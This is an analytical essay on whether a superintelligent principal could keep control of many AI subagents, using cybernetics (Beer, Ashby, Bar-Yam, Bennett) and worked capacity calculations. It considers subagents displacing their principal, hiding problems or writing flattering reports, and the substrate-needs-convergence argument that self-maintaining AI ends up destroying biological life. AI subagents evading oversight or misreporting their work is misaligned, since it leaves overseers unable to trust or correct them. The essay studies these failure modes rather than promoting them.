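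A man who worked with co-operatives once asked Beer whether the viable system model required authority and obedience at any point. By his account, Beer replied that it required no hierarchical management of any kind. Beer regarded managerial authority as a crude solution that only looked easy in the short term, and thought an efficient business should give everyone as much autonomy as possible. The account is available from Metaphorum (2022), a group that develops uses of the model.

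Beer's rule was to restrict the units' variety only as far as the system needs to keep its identity. Some restriction is unavoidable, because units that are free to go their own ways can't be relied on to act together. Beer compared autonomy to breathing, which people can safely forget about but will override to gulp in air when running for a bus. Management may likewise intervene if it has a good reason and understands the effects.

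Beer thought company takeovers showed what happens at both extremes. Buyers always promise to respect a new subsidiary's autonomy, but Beer called this "poppycock," because joining two companies inevitably takes variety from the one bought. Yet a buyer that leaves the subsidiary with all its variety is very likely to face a takeover bid from it. A superintelligence could make either mistake with its subagents. If they had too little freedom, they would keep referring problems back to it, and if they had too much, they might be able to displace it.

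Beer generally had people in mind as the delegates. He told the group at the hotel that organisations always end up with people and that there are no organisations of computers, although his paper allows that a viable system might be a computer network. The difference between people and computers matters because people already have limits. Beer pointed out that their upbringing and the roles they agree to play in a firm constrain what they do. A new accountant could do an enormous number of things but will never consider most of them. AI subagents may learn some of the same limits from human writing, but their designers would have to check this and supply any that were missing.

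Most of the evidence that the model works comes from consultancy. Beer listed uses in steel, shipbuilding, insurance, railways, health services and several governments, the largest in Salvador Allende's Chile between 1971 and 1973. He said a skilled user could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, including some the client had deliberately hidden. But nobody had kept a systematic archive of these cases, and he did not claim to have brought about massive change. His record is fair evidence that the model works as a checklist for finding faults, but it does not establish how much more a manager can control by following it.

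### Counting variety

One problem with variety engineering is that its users seldom count the variety. Graham Berrisford's *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, a page on his personal website, points out that something described by N variables, each with two possible values, has 2ᴺ possible states, so a citizen who is either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist has four. A large business may keep track of thousands of kinds of variable, and Berrisford concludes that its variety is "incalculable."

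Three thousand two-way variables have a number of possible states with more than 900 digits, but this variety is easy to write down as at most 3,000 bits. It is much harder to determine which variables matter to the goal and how often each combination occurs.

Beer argued that managers rarely need an exact count of variety. They can see that three men with a planning board and no computers don't have the variety to schedule a whole steelworks, just as one can see whether a coat fits without measuring the coat or the person. When a loop is in balance, he argued, nobody needs to measure anything, because everything is running quietly.

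Comparisons like these will expose a gross shortage of variety, but they are little help when the two sides have similar variety. Smooth running is even weaker evidence, since a system may be running smoothly only because nothing serious has happened to it yet. The reasoning can also become circular. If success proves that a manager had requisite variety and failure proves that he lacked it, no result could count against the theory. When critics called Ashby's law a tautology, Beer replied that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong, and that managers constantly act as if the law were false. That is a good defence of the law, but it does not show how much variety a particular manager has.

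Schwaninger and Ott later tried to make counting variety more definite, starting from Ashby's remark that variety depends on the observer. A light bulb has two states for someone reading a book, on and off. An electrician needs to distinguish at least three, because a bulb that is off may be intact or broken. Anyone measuring variety therefore has to decide who the observer is and what to count, such as components, states, kinds of behaviour, disturbances or responses.

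Schwaninger and Ott then count the possible designs of a catering business. With five choices to make, such as products and distribution channels, and four options for each, there are 4⁵ or 1,024 designs. A finer list of eleven choices gives 4¹¹, or more than four million. Fixing four of those choices in advance reduces the number to 16,384. So one can count variety once somebody has drawn up a list of choices, but the total depends on the list, as with Ashby's penny stamp. It rose from a thousand to four million partly because they had split "products" into three choices. They admit that their numbers are very abstract and would not be enough to describe a real organisation.

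Their online business suggests a more practical measure, although it counts cases rather than states. A firm can record how many problems reach each level, how many are settled there and how many are passed up. A superintelligence could collect the same figures from its subagents. The number of cases would reliably indicate the number of bits only if each case took about the same amount of selection to resolve, and the 300 that no one at a lower level can resolve will probably take more than most. The records would also omit any problem that a subagent missed or chose not to report, so the superintelligence would still need audits.

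## The objection that every delegate adds variety of its own

A superintelligence that relied on subagents would probably use subagents to audit them too. An auditor can break down, misjudge what it sees or drift, so something would have to watch the auditors as well. The objection to amplification is that the same is true of every delegate. The strongest form of the objection is that the trouble delegates cause grows faster than the trouble they remove, so beyond some number, adding more of them reduces control.

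### Why more parts usually mean more disturbance

The premise comes from the chapter on very large systems in which Ashby set out the limit on a single regulator. He wrote that size makes a brain or an economy hard to regulate because it tends to bring more variety in the disturbances, and he warned readers not to blame size itself. He gave two main reasons for the added variety. If a system has many parts and the regulator is unsure what state any of them starts in, that uncertainty counts as disturbance. Each part that is not sealed off from its surroundings also lets in its own outside influences. He added that other things have to be equal and that the components need some independence from one another.

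Both reasons apply to subagents. A principal that runs a power grid through a thousand subagents will not know exactly what each has concluded from yesterday's readings, and each will receive messages and measurements that the principal never sees. Identical copies working from the same data have much less variety between them than a thousand different subagents would, but they also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, which is a serious drawback if some of them are there to check the others.

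The principal can't solve the problem by counting its delegates as part of the regulator instead of part of the world. Ashby thought such boundaries were often arbitrary. Someone studying one cow in a herd could treat the other cattle as sources of disturbance or include them in the system, and the conclusions need not change significantly. If delegates count as part of the regulator, their mistakes are responses that carry no information about the disturbances. In the longer form of Ashby's law, such responses do not lower the minimum variety of outcomes.

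Delegates also disturb one another. In a short passage on game theory, Ashby described several players acting on the same machine, each trying to reach its own goal. If they learn as his homeostat did, a player dissatisfied with the result will change strategy at the next play. This disturbs the others, who may then change their own strategies. Ashby remarked that he had not explicitly considered competition between regulators until then. His example of the two thousand rooms involves no such competition, since no air-conditioner has to cope with another.

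Supplementation, the extra selection that lets a delegate surpass its maker, has a drawback too. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify everything a trained subagent would do, and its maker supplied a thousand of them. Training data, chance and the environment then determined the other 999,000. Ashby did not draw this conclusion, but his accounting of selection seems to imply that the further a delegate goes beyond its maker's specification, the more its behaviour depends on sources the maker did not choose. The maker can test the result, but a test that one candidate in a thousand passes supplies only about ten more bits.

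### Whether a principal has to model its delegates

A principal that regulates its delegates may also need to model them, and a full model of a thousand capable subagents could take more capacity than the original task. The usual support for this worry is the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," but they proved a narrower claim than the title states.

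The theorem concerns regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, with the lowest entropy. If a regulator's responses to the same state of the system sometimes lead to outcome *a* and sometimes to *b*, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. If several responses to a state give the same outcome, the simplest of the best regulators uses only one of them. It therefore follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and this rule is the "model" in the title.

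Such a model can be tiny. If a supervisor can only restart a subagent or leave it alone, the best rule sorts the subagent's states into two classes, even if there are a trillion states. The theorem also does not cover regulators that are good enough but not optimal, and critics have questioned whether the proof fully supports the paper's title.

But a rule is only useful if the principal can find it and tell which class a delegate is in. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) the view that an internal model and enough responses do not ensure effective regulation. He also draws on control theory's concept of an unobservable state, which the controller can never determine. For example, two subagents might report only their combined output. If one produces five units too many and the other five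 too few, the total is correct, and the principal cannot detect the errors from it. The principal would need another channel, such as an audit, which would use up some of the principal's capacity.

### How many delegates a principal can supervise

A simple model helps show when delegates are worth having. Suppose a principal can handle C bits an hour, and each delegate absorbs *a* bits an hour but leaves the principal *v* bits an hour, including the trouble the delegate itself causes. The principal can then supervise at most C/*v* delegates, which together absorb *a*C/*v* bits an hour.

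If C is 100, *a* is 10 and *v* is 0.1, the principal can supervise 1,000 delegates, which together absorb 10,000 bits an hour, a hundred times what the principal could handle alone. The gain is *a*/*v*, so delegation increases the variety that can be handled whenever a delegate absorbs more than it leaves for the principal. Most useful delegates would meet that condition, and the objection would fail if it were the only one.

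The calculation assumes, however, that a delegate causes the same amount of trouble however many others there are. Suppose instead that each pair of delegates causes a further 0.001 bits of trouble an hour, perhaps by duplicating work or passing on bad information. This is only a hundredth of what a single delegate leaves, but a thousand delegates make 499,500 pairs, which would cause about 500 bits of trouble an hour, five times the principal's capacity. If *w* is the trouble per pair, the number of delegates, *n*, has to satisfy

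*nv* + *wn*(*n* − 1)/2 ≤ C

With these numbers, the limit falls to about 358 delegates, who together absorb 3,580 bits an hour. The principal uses about 64 of its 100 bits on trouble between delegates and the other 36 on what individual delegates leave unhandled.

Trouble between pairs of delegates limits how much extra capacity helps the principal. If the principal could handle 10,000 bits an hour instead of 100, it could supervise 100,000 delegates if pairs caused no trouble, but only about 4,370 if they did. In the second case, a hundred times the capacity would allow only about twelve times as many delegates. Once most of the trouble comes from pairs, the limit grows roughly with the square root of C, so a superintelligence could not rely on its speed to supervise ever more delegates.

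The objection holds for a workforce in which everyone affects everyone else, but few organisations are like that. If the delegates worked in teams of ten and clashed only with their own teammates, each could clash with nine others instead of hundreds, and the principal could supervise about 950 delegates. Whether the principal can divide the work this way depends on the task.

### Adding layers of supervisors

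A principal that has reached its limit can appoint supervisors, and then supervisors of supervisors. Suppose again that pairs cause no trouble, and that every supervisor has the principal's capacity of 100 bits an hour. If each delegate and each supervisor leaves 0.1 bits an hour for the level above, the principal and each supervisor can look after 1,000 subordinates. Two levels of supervision, counting the principal's own, then cover a million delegates, three cover a billion, and the hierarchy can keep growing without limit.

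For this to work, the residual variety that each node passes up must not grow with its height in the hierarchy. This is demanding, because a supervisor that receives 100 bits an hour from its 1,000 delegates has to settle 99.9 per cent of it while adding almost no variety of its own. There is also some reason to expect the residual variety to grow, because the problems that lower levels pass up are the ones they could not solve.

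Suppose that each supervisor passed up ten times as much as each of its subordinates. A first-level supervisor could still oversee 1,000 delegates, but it would pass up 1 bit instead of 0.1, so a second-level supervisor could oversee only 100 first-level supervisors. A third-level supervisor could oversee only ten second-level supervisors, and a fourth-level supervisor only one third-level supervisor. The hierarchy could not grow past a million delegates, however many levels the principal added.

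If the residue grew more slowly, only doubling at each level, five levels of supervision would cover nearly a trillion delegates before reaching the limit. A growing residue therefore rules out unlimited layering, but the limit may be much higher than the principal needs.

### The argument that a self-sufficient AI cannot control its own parts

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, go further. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, could control the effects of its own components well enough to stay safe. Their theory is known as substrate needs convergence. As *Substrate Needs Convergence* explains, it concerns AI systems comprehensive enough to form machine ecosystems that sustain themselves and persist over time. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps, which run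 roughly as follows:

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. These effects include new components that act to promote growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those components over ones that serve the AI's original goals.
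5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Goals that serve the components' own needs gradually replace the original ones.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore eventually destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

The steps about living things matter less here. If the rest of the argument is right, a superintelligence would lose control of its subagents even if it had no rivals and began with exactly the goals its makers wanted.

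The limits on sensing and prediction are hard to dispute, and they resemble Ashby's limit on a single regulator. The claim about new components is also plausible for machinery that learns. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in a component's memory, or the component might learn new code from its inputs or be connected to other parts in a new way. The summary compares the harmful variants to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of these cells, but some resist it and kill the host. The author leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better or worse than an immune system.

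Defenders and critics largely agree that the dispute depends on whether preventing such changes takes more control than any system can have. Ellen argued in the discussion of her essay *The Control Problem* that control and evolution both work through feedback, but on different scales. A controller can act only on effects that it can detect, model and correct. Selection acts on any physical effect that helps a component survive or multiply, whether or not the controller has detected it. According to Ellen, greater intelligence doesn't close this gap because it requires more components, which can interact in more ways, so the share of its own effects that the system can control falls as the system grows. In terms of the earlier calculation, trouble between the parts would eventually outgrow any capacity.

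The summary treats the same issue as a prediction problem. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a model of their paths can grow until its forecasts are useless. A superintelligence could manage its own side effects much more easily if they behaved like the gas.

One reader objected that small errors need not accumulate, since people already operate complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a superintelligence could stay well within its abilities and use extra resources for backups. Another thought the argument assumed an incompetent superintelligence that devoted too little of its processing to finding and correcting such errors. The reply was that the task is impossible, so allocating resources better would not help. That reply works only if someone has already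 shown that the task is impossible.

Ellen had a better answer to the point about backups. She argued that redundancy works for aircraft software because conditions are stable and engineers know what they must protect, whereas machinery that keeps learning and rebuilding itself may come to work in ways its original safeguards don't cover. Another defender cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite tighter controls introduced after two earlier disasters. The case shows that several checks can fail together, but it is weak evidence that they must, because such failures are rare.

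A commenter called Mitchell accepted that the evolutionary pressure was real but saw no reason why it had to win. He thought that whether a mind can manage its own parts depends on the mind and the world. He suggested that a superintelligence might stay stable for aeons using massively redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once for anything to go wrong. He also pointed out that the claim of impossibility is false in some toy worlds, so its proponents had to identify what made our world different. Ellen replied that a critic would first need to show that the forces of selection were simple enough for the machinery to model. But this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because anyone who claims that something is impossible for every possible system has to prove it. Another reader thought that the impossibility claim was more asserted than proven.

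The proponents have acknowledged that they lack a mathematical proof. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, they explained that Landry had formalised his reasoning in a mix of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers could not easily follow. Anders Sandberg, a researcher working with the proponents, described a toy model that might allow a rigorous test. It uses binary functions to represent the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness," or how much they mix information, and the aim is to find when the alignment system can still make the AI produce the desired output. The reading list for the *Limits to Control Workshop* lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg and two colleagues as forthcoming.

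The comparison between control and selection also has a gap. Selection may act on far more effects than a controller can track, but components can spread only if something makes more of them, and the controller could restrict that production. If a superintelligence allowed only one closely guarded factory to make subagents, always from the same checked original, selection would have little to act on. Defenders of the argument accept that machines can reliably correct errors in individual bits.

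Replacing the subagents has a drawback. It would erase whatever they had learned, and Ashby's answer to unforeseen disturbances was a regulator that learns. The superintelligence might also do the selecting itself by accident. If it made more copies of whichever subagents sent the best reports, it would favour good reports, which Beer's salesman Tom could write on a beach without doing his job.

Another commenter argued that if people can work out that an aligned superintelligence will not stay aligned, the superintelligence presumably could too, and it might then choose to shut itself down. A defender replied that this assumes it is still aligned when it finds out. Even so, a superintelligence that noticed the problem early could take the much milder step of adding no more components before they caused more trouble than it could handle, as the principal in the earlier example would stop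 at 358 delegates.

### Variety that never reaches the goal

One reply to the objection is that much of a delegate's variety is harmless, since only what threatens the goal counts as disturbance. A subagent could translate a paragraph in thousands of acceptable ways, and none of that variety belongs in *v*.

Chin and colleagues draw a related distinction between losing control of an AI system and losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A principal might keep a power grid running without knowing how its subagents schedule repairs. But they also argue that AI systems can make people lose control through disruption alone, without gaining any control themselves. Subagents with no ambitions could likewise ruin a principal's plans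 by getting in the way often enough.

Whether a state is harmless also depends on what the delegate can affect. A mistaken belief about tomorrow's rainfall matters little in a subagent that translates documents, but it could be disastrous in one that operates dams. As delegates become more powerful and better connected, the principal can safely ignore less of their variety.

### Keeping delegates narrow

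A principal could limit this risk by giving each delegate a narrow task and few means of affecting anything else. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. It could consist of many services, each performing a task such as translation or engineering design. Together they could cover nearly everything people want AI to do, including developing new services.

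A system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, where knowing a lot about the world can help a system that only translates. He argued that restricting a service's information and resources at its boundaries would constrain what it can do, even if nobody understood its inner workings. He also thought services could check one another, and that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

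In the earlier calculation, each narrow delegate would leave less trouble but also absorb less disturbance. The table, again using invented figures, shows what might happen with a principal that can handle 100 bits an hour.

| Bits each delegate absorbs | Bits each delegate leaves | Trouble per pair, in bits | Most delegates | Total bits absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
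| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 358 | 3,580 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 437 | 2,185 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,318 | 6,590 |

If narrower delegates clash as much as before, the principal's total falls from 3,580 bits to 2,185, because it can supervise only a few more delegates and each does half as much. If narrowing also cuts the trouble between pairs to a tenth, the total rises to 6,590 bits. Drexler's boundaries might achieve this, since a service that has its own budget and sees only its own inputs has few ways to disturb the others. But dividing a job into smaller services creates more handovers, each of which can go wrong.

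Drexler wrote that services would mitigate the difficulties of controlling highly capable AI agents but not solve them, and that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. The service that develops other services would probably be especially hard to keep narrow, because its mistakes could affect everything it made.

Narrow services may also leave gaps between their tasks. A flood could simultaneously damage a substation, cut off the communications network and block the roads that repair crews need. If no service were responsible for the combination, the principal would have to deal with it. The principal could appoint a broader delegate for such emergencies, but that delegate would need access to the grid, the network and the roads, which would give it many more ways to cause trouble.

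## Why independent action and joint action compete

A principal could have its narrow delegates act together whenever a flood came, instead of appointing a broad delegate for emergencies. But delegates that have to act together are less free to act separately. People who think structure decides whether delegation works start from this trade-off. They argue that a workforce's total variety is a poor guide to what it can control, because the same delegates may be able to meet a thousand small disturbances or one large one, depending on how they work together.

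In *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004), Yaneer Bar-Yam pointed out that Ashby's law does not account for a controller's components. A thousand subagents that each run one pump might be able to respond to every local fault and still fail to drain a valley, if draining it requires all the pumps to follow one plan. Bar-Yam therefore proposed a multiscale law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances have at every scale on which they occur.

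### Scale and the complexity profile

In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019), Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the scale of a behaviour as the number of parts that coordinate to produce it. They define a system's complexity as the length of its description in bits, which amounts to its variety. A complexity profile gives a system's complexity at each scale. A gas takes longer to describe molecule by molecule than a person made of the same molecules, because the gas has more possible arrangements. At larger scales the person is far more complex, because the gas has little to describe except its temperature and pressure.

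As a simple example of the trade-off, suppose N agents each have two states, and so one bit of variety. If they act independently, they have N bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale, because no two of them coordinate. If they act in lockstep, they have only one bit, but at every scale up to N, because a single choice moves all of them. If they form groups of *g* that each act as a unit, they have N/*g* bits at every scale up to *g*. The table shows the results for a thousand agents.

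| How the agents act | Bits at each scale | Scales covered | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 1 only | 1,000 |
| In groups of 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 1,000 |
| In groups of 100 | 10 | 1 to 100 | 1,000 |
| In lockstep | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a thousand delegates with two possible actions each, the complexity summed over all scales is always 1,000 bits. Bar-Yam's *Multiscale complexity/entropy* (2004) gives the general rule that organisation changes the complexity at particular scales but not the total. Delegates that are free to answer a thousand separate faults therefore can't act as one at the same moment, and delegates in lockstep can do only two things as a group.

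The sum rule applies only to a fixed set of parts with fixed behaviours. A factory that puts all its workers on one assembly line can make many copies of a few products. If the workers work separately, they can make many different products, but few copies of each. New machinery or more workers could increase both the range of products and the number of copies. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that connecting two parts may give each new behaviours, as when two people start talking. The sum rule therefore describes how a principal can divide the variety it has, but the principal can still acquire more.

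The best division depends on the disturbances. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's military example, an army that can do more on a large scale has the advantage in an open field, while a guerrilla force with more variety on a small scale has the advantage in jungle or mountains. They did not calculate profiles for these forces but, like Beer, they argue that rough comparisons are enough when the mismatch is large.

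### What the multiscale law proves

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam later turned the law into a theorem in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). They pair each part of the controller, *x*, with a part of the environment, *y*, which has a separate state for every situation that needs a different response from *x*. The controller matches its environment if H(*y*|*x*) = 0 for every pair, meaning that knowing what *x* is doing is enough to tell which situation it faces. For instance, the thermostats in two rooms must be able to vary independently if the rooms need heat at unrelated times, and must be correlated if the rooms' needs are correlated.

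Calculating a profile involves cutting the system into two pieces, then three, and so on until every part is separate. The complexity at scale 1 is the variety of the whole system. At each larger scale *n*, the complexity is the information shared by the two pieces that are separated by the cut that brings the total to *n*. For example, a system might have four two-state agents, with agents 1 and 2 always doing the same thing and agents 3 and 4 acting independently. The whole system then has three bits of variety. Cutting it into {1, 3} and {2, 4} separates two pieces that share one bit. The complexity is therefore three bits at scale 1 and one bit at scale 2, for a total of four bits.

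The theorem is that a controller that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, provided both are divided into parts in the same way. The main step in the proof is that any two parts of the controller share at least as much information as the corresponding parts of the environment, because each part of the controller carries full information about its own part of the environment.

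This result did not hold in general under an earlier definition of the profile, because adding parts to a system could lower its complexity at large scales. A controller that matched its environment might then wrongly seem to fall short. Researchers had proved the law only for systems made of independent blocks whose members all behave alike, such as the groups in the table.

A controller can satisfy the law and still fail, because it may have enough responses but choose the wrong ones. The theorem can therefore prove that a controller will fail but never that it will succeed. It is useful because it exposes failures that a single total would hide. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's example, an army of ants may have more fine-grained complexity than its environment but can move a large object only if many ants coordinate.

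Some disturbances are also too small to need a response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) uses the example of raindrops, which a large surface can deflect without moving. The paper presents this distinction as missing from Ashby's law, although Ashby's term K, which accounts for what the surroundings absorb, covers much the same case.

### Ways to have some of both

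The theorem leaves out how parts come to act alike. Two unconnected thermostats will switch on together if both rooms get cold at once. Likewise, subagents that each detect rising water at their own stations could all open their sluices without an order from the principal. Joint action needs joint control only when some subagents cannot see the disturbance or would not know what to do about it.

Subagents could also alternate between independent and joint action. Suppose that a thousand two-state subagents make their own choices in 99 hours out of 100 and all make the same choice in the remaining hour. Because joint action is rare, their variety at the smallest scale falls only from 1,000 bits to about 990, and the missing ten bits appear at larger scales. But during that hour no subagent can respond to a local disturbance that needs a different choice, and every subagent has to know when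 the hour starts.

A principal that couldn't accept such a gap could reserve some subagents for joint action. If 900 of the subagents always acted independently and 100 always acted in lockstep, they would have 901 bits at scale 1 and one bit at every other scale up to 100. They could deal with small and large disturbances at the same time, but no more than 100 of them could ever act together on a large one.

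In *Special Operations Forces* (2016), Norman and Bar-Yam compare this arrangement to the body. Muscles and nerves coordinate many parts to dodge a car or catch a ball, while immune cells act largely on their own against threats far too small for muscles to handle. They argue that special forces could be to conventional armies what immune cells are to muscles, though this analogy would need military evidence to support it. They also argue, more generally, that a hierarchy suits large disturbances because it filters out local detail on the way up and sends one decision down to many people. But someone responding to a small disturbance needs the local detail that the hierarchy filters out.

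The groups also have to match the tasks. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two pairs of friends who have to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds and can coordinate only with their own friend. If each pair takes a couch, both couches move. If the pairs split up, neither couch moves, although the four people have the same abilities. The formal theory covers this case because it requires every subset of a controller to match its own part of the environment at every scale. A principal that grouped its subagents by utility, with one group for electricity and another for roads, could have the same problem in a flood that required one group per valley.

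### The limit on strict hierarchies

A strict hierarchy has no sideways links, so any decision that involves several members has to go through a shared superior. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that in such a hierarchy, decisions about what the whole organisation does can't be more complex than the person or group at the top can manage.

Their formal paper includes a hierarchy of seven people: a leader, two subordinates and two more people under each of them. Suppose each person has three yes-or-no choices to make. If everyone copies the leader in all three, the hierarchy has three bits at every scale up to seven. If everyone copies the leader in one choice and makes the other two independently, it has fifteen bits at scale 1 but only one bit at each scale from 2 to 7. Either way, the bits add up to 21 across the seven scales. The leader can give up joint control to get more local variety, but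 in both cases the leader's own choices limit how many ways all seven people can act together.

This limit can be reconciled with Ashby's argument about regulation in stages, in which he held that a regulator can bring about another with far more capacity than its own. In his example of twenty mechanics and their two thousand air-conditioners, each air-conditioner deals with one room, so nearly all the extra regulation is at the smallest scale, where the limit does not apply. The cerebral cortex is a harder case, because it directs the whole body and has much more variety than the genes that began its development. But the limit still holds if one counts the cortex, rather than the genes, as the top of the hierarchy.

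A superintelligence could therefore exceed its own limit on joint action by building a more capable coordinator, but the coordinator would then make the joint decisions. The superintelligence would keep only the control it gets from choosing the coordinator's goals, testing it and replacing it. Ashby and Bar-Yam are compatible on this reading, but a principal can't use Ashby's method to make a wider range of large-scale decisions itself.

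The limit on hierarchies has to be proved separately from the multiscale theorem, which leaves out how orders travel. An argument from information theory proves it under strict conditions. If two branches of a hierarchy have nothing in common except an order from the top, any information their actions share must come from that order, so a ten-bit order can coordinate them in at most 1,024 ways. The argument fails if the branches communicate with each other or observe the same event, such as a heatwave, because they then share information that didn't come from the top.

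Choosing the right joint action may also be much harder than having enough actions available. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam consider a system with ten possible behaviours in an environment with ten possible conditions. Picking one behaviour takes about 3.3 bits, but finding the right way to pair behaviours with conditions takes nearly 22 bits, because there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. If the same conditions keep returning, the top has to find the pairing only once, which is the gain from repetition that Ashby described. New conditions that affect the whole system are much harder to handle.

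They call the failure of command economies a stark example, because allocating a country's resources and labour was too complex for any person or committee. This is reasonable evidence about human planners. A superintelligence would be able to handle much more complexity, and the history of central planning gives little idea of whether an economy would still be too complex for it.

Sideways links can get around the limit. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that cities copy one another's successful policies, which lets them reach large-scale decisions more complex than any single city could make. Links that are too strong produce groupthink because everyone copies everyone else, while links that are too weak provide little coordination. For a principal, such links also reintroduce the problems between pairs of delegates.

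### The Law of the Stack

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University reaches a related conclusion from a different theory. He describes systems as stacks of layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, or hardware, programming languages and programs. According to his "Law of the Stack", how adaptable a layer can be is limited by how much freedom the layer below leaves it.

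In his theory, each layer has a vocabulary, a finite list of conditions that it can express. A policy commits the layer to some of these conditions. The policy's "weakness" is the number of ways to complete it with further compatible conditions, counting the option of adding none. A weak policy therefore leaves many options open. Each completion supplies at most one item in the vocabulary of the layer above. If the lower policy has weakness *w*, the upper layer has at most *w* items to combine, which makes at most 2ʷ possible statements. Bennett's law follows from this count:

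utility + number of correct outputs ≤ 2ʷ

Utility here means how much room the upper layer's weakest correct policy has beyond what its task requires. If the lower policy has three completions, the left-hand side can be at most 8; if it has ten, at most 1,024.

This is a theorem, but it supports delegation less strongly than Bennett suggests. A lower policy with a hundred completions gives a ceiling above 10³⁰, so the inequality matters mainly when the lower layer is almost rigid. A fixed layer can also leave many options open. For example, a processor's instruction set doesn't change while a computer is running, yet the computer can run an enormous range of programs. Bennett argues, plausibly, that a system able to change its lower layers could also change which options the upper layers have. But the inequality limits only the number of options and doesn't show where control has to be.

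His distinction between delegation and distribution is useful in either case. Spreading a job over many graphics processors distributes the work but gives no processor any control of its own. Unlike Beer's autonomous units, a thousand subagents following a detailed script would let the principal do more work without relieving it of decisions.

Bennett also describes how tight rules can make joint action impossible. Suppose that a pump subagent can do its job under plan A or B, and a grid subagent can do its job under plan B or C, so they can cooperate on plan B. If the principal then forbids the pump subagent from using B, each still has a plan it can follow, but no plan suits both. Bennett compares the result to cancer, in which cells stop serving the body and pursue their own goals, though he says the comparison is purely an analogy. Delegates must give up some freedom to act together,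 as the sum rule shows, but a principal that takes away the wrong freedom may lose both independent and joint action.

### Delay and distance

Even a principal with ample capacity has to wait for signals. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a superintelligence controls a power station 10,000 kilometres away by cable, news of a fault takes 50 milliseconds to reach it, and its order takes another 50 to return. If a switch has to open within 20 milliseconds to save the equipment, the superintelligence learns of the fault too late to save it.

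In general, if signals travel at speed *v* and a response has to arrive within time *t*, the controller can be at most *vt*/2 away. For the switch, that is 2,000 kilometres, even if the decision takes no time. This limit follows from the speed of signals, not from an analogy with armies or cells. A cable with more capacity would carry more information but wouldn't deliver it sooner. Thinking faster wouldn't help either. A system that took a billion steps a second would take a hundred million of them while it waited for one exchange with the power station. A radio exchange with a factory on Mars would take 25 minutes when the planet is 225 million kilometres away.

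The principal can avoid the delay if it can predict the disturbance. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), Gershenson notes that a controller can act in advance when a system is predictable and has to rely more on adaptation when it is not. A superintelligence could tell a distant station to prepare for tomorrow's storm, but something at the station would have to respond to a fault that gave no warning.

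Gershenson's example of local control is a set of traffic lights that adjust to the vehicles around them. He reports that they came close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density, and he compares them with a traditional method that does not adapt. This shows that local control can work very well, but not that it is better than a central controller that receives all the same information in time.

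A principal can give its delegates local control and still set the goal. Bennett cites the military practice of "mission command," in which the units closest to events may depart from detailed orders to serve the commander's intent. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes a similar division within a single AI agent, where a fast loop keeps the agent on its current goal and a slow loop revises the goal when corrections keep failing. A principal could leave the fast loops to its delegates and run the slow ones itself. Under both proposals, it is still difficult to plan for agents that each have different information.

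Delay also limits joint action. If delegates are 10,000 kilometres apart and only one of them sees a disturbance, the others can't respond for at least 50 milliseconds. Agreeing beforehand on a time to act doesn't help them respond to a disturbance they didn't foresee. Disturbances that are both fast and large are the hardest to meet, because many delegates have to act together before any message can reach them. They can do this if each can detect the disturbance for itself and already has a suitable rule. When a large power station fails, for instance, the frequency falls across the whole grid, and the remaining stations can each measure the drop and raise their output. If no rule fits the disturbance, the delegates have to wait for a message or act separately.

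## Whether control loss builds up from layer to layer

A message that passes through several levels of a hierarchy arrives late and may be changed on the way. At each level, an agent interprets its orders and writes new ones for the level below. If each step loses a little of the principal's intention, a tall hierarchy could lose most of it. Economists who studied bureaucracies and firms in the 1960s expected these losses to compound, but earlier work on unreliable computer parts had given a reason to think they don't have to.

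### Orders that change on the way down

The economist Gordon Tullock drew on his nine years at the US State Department in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). Econlib, an economics website, quotes his account of "whispering down the lane," in which a message changes as officials repeat it in turn. Tullock expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, but strictly, the part that survives intact shrinks exponentially. If each person garbles a tenth of what reaches them intact, the loss after one, two and three people is 10, 19 and about 27 per cent, so each extra person adds slightly less loss than the one before.

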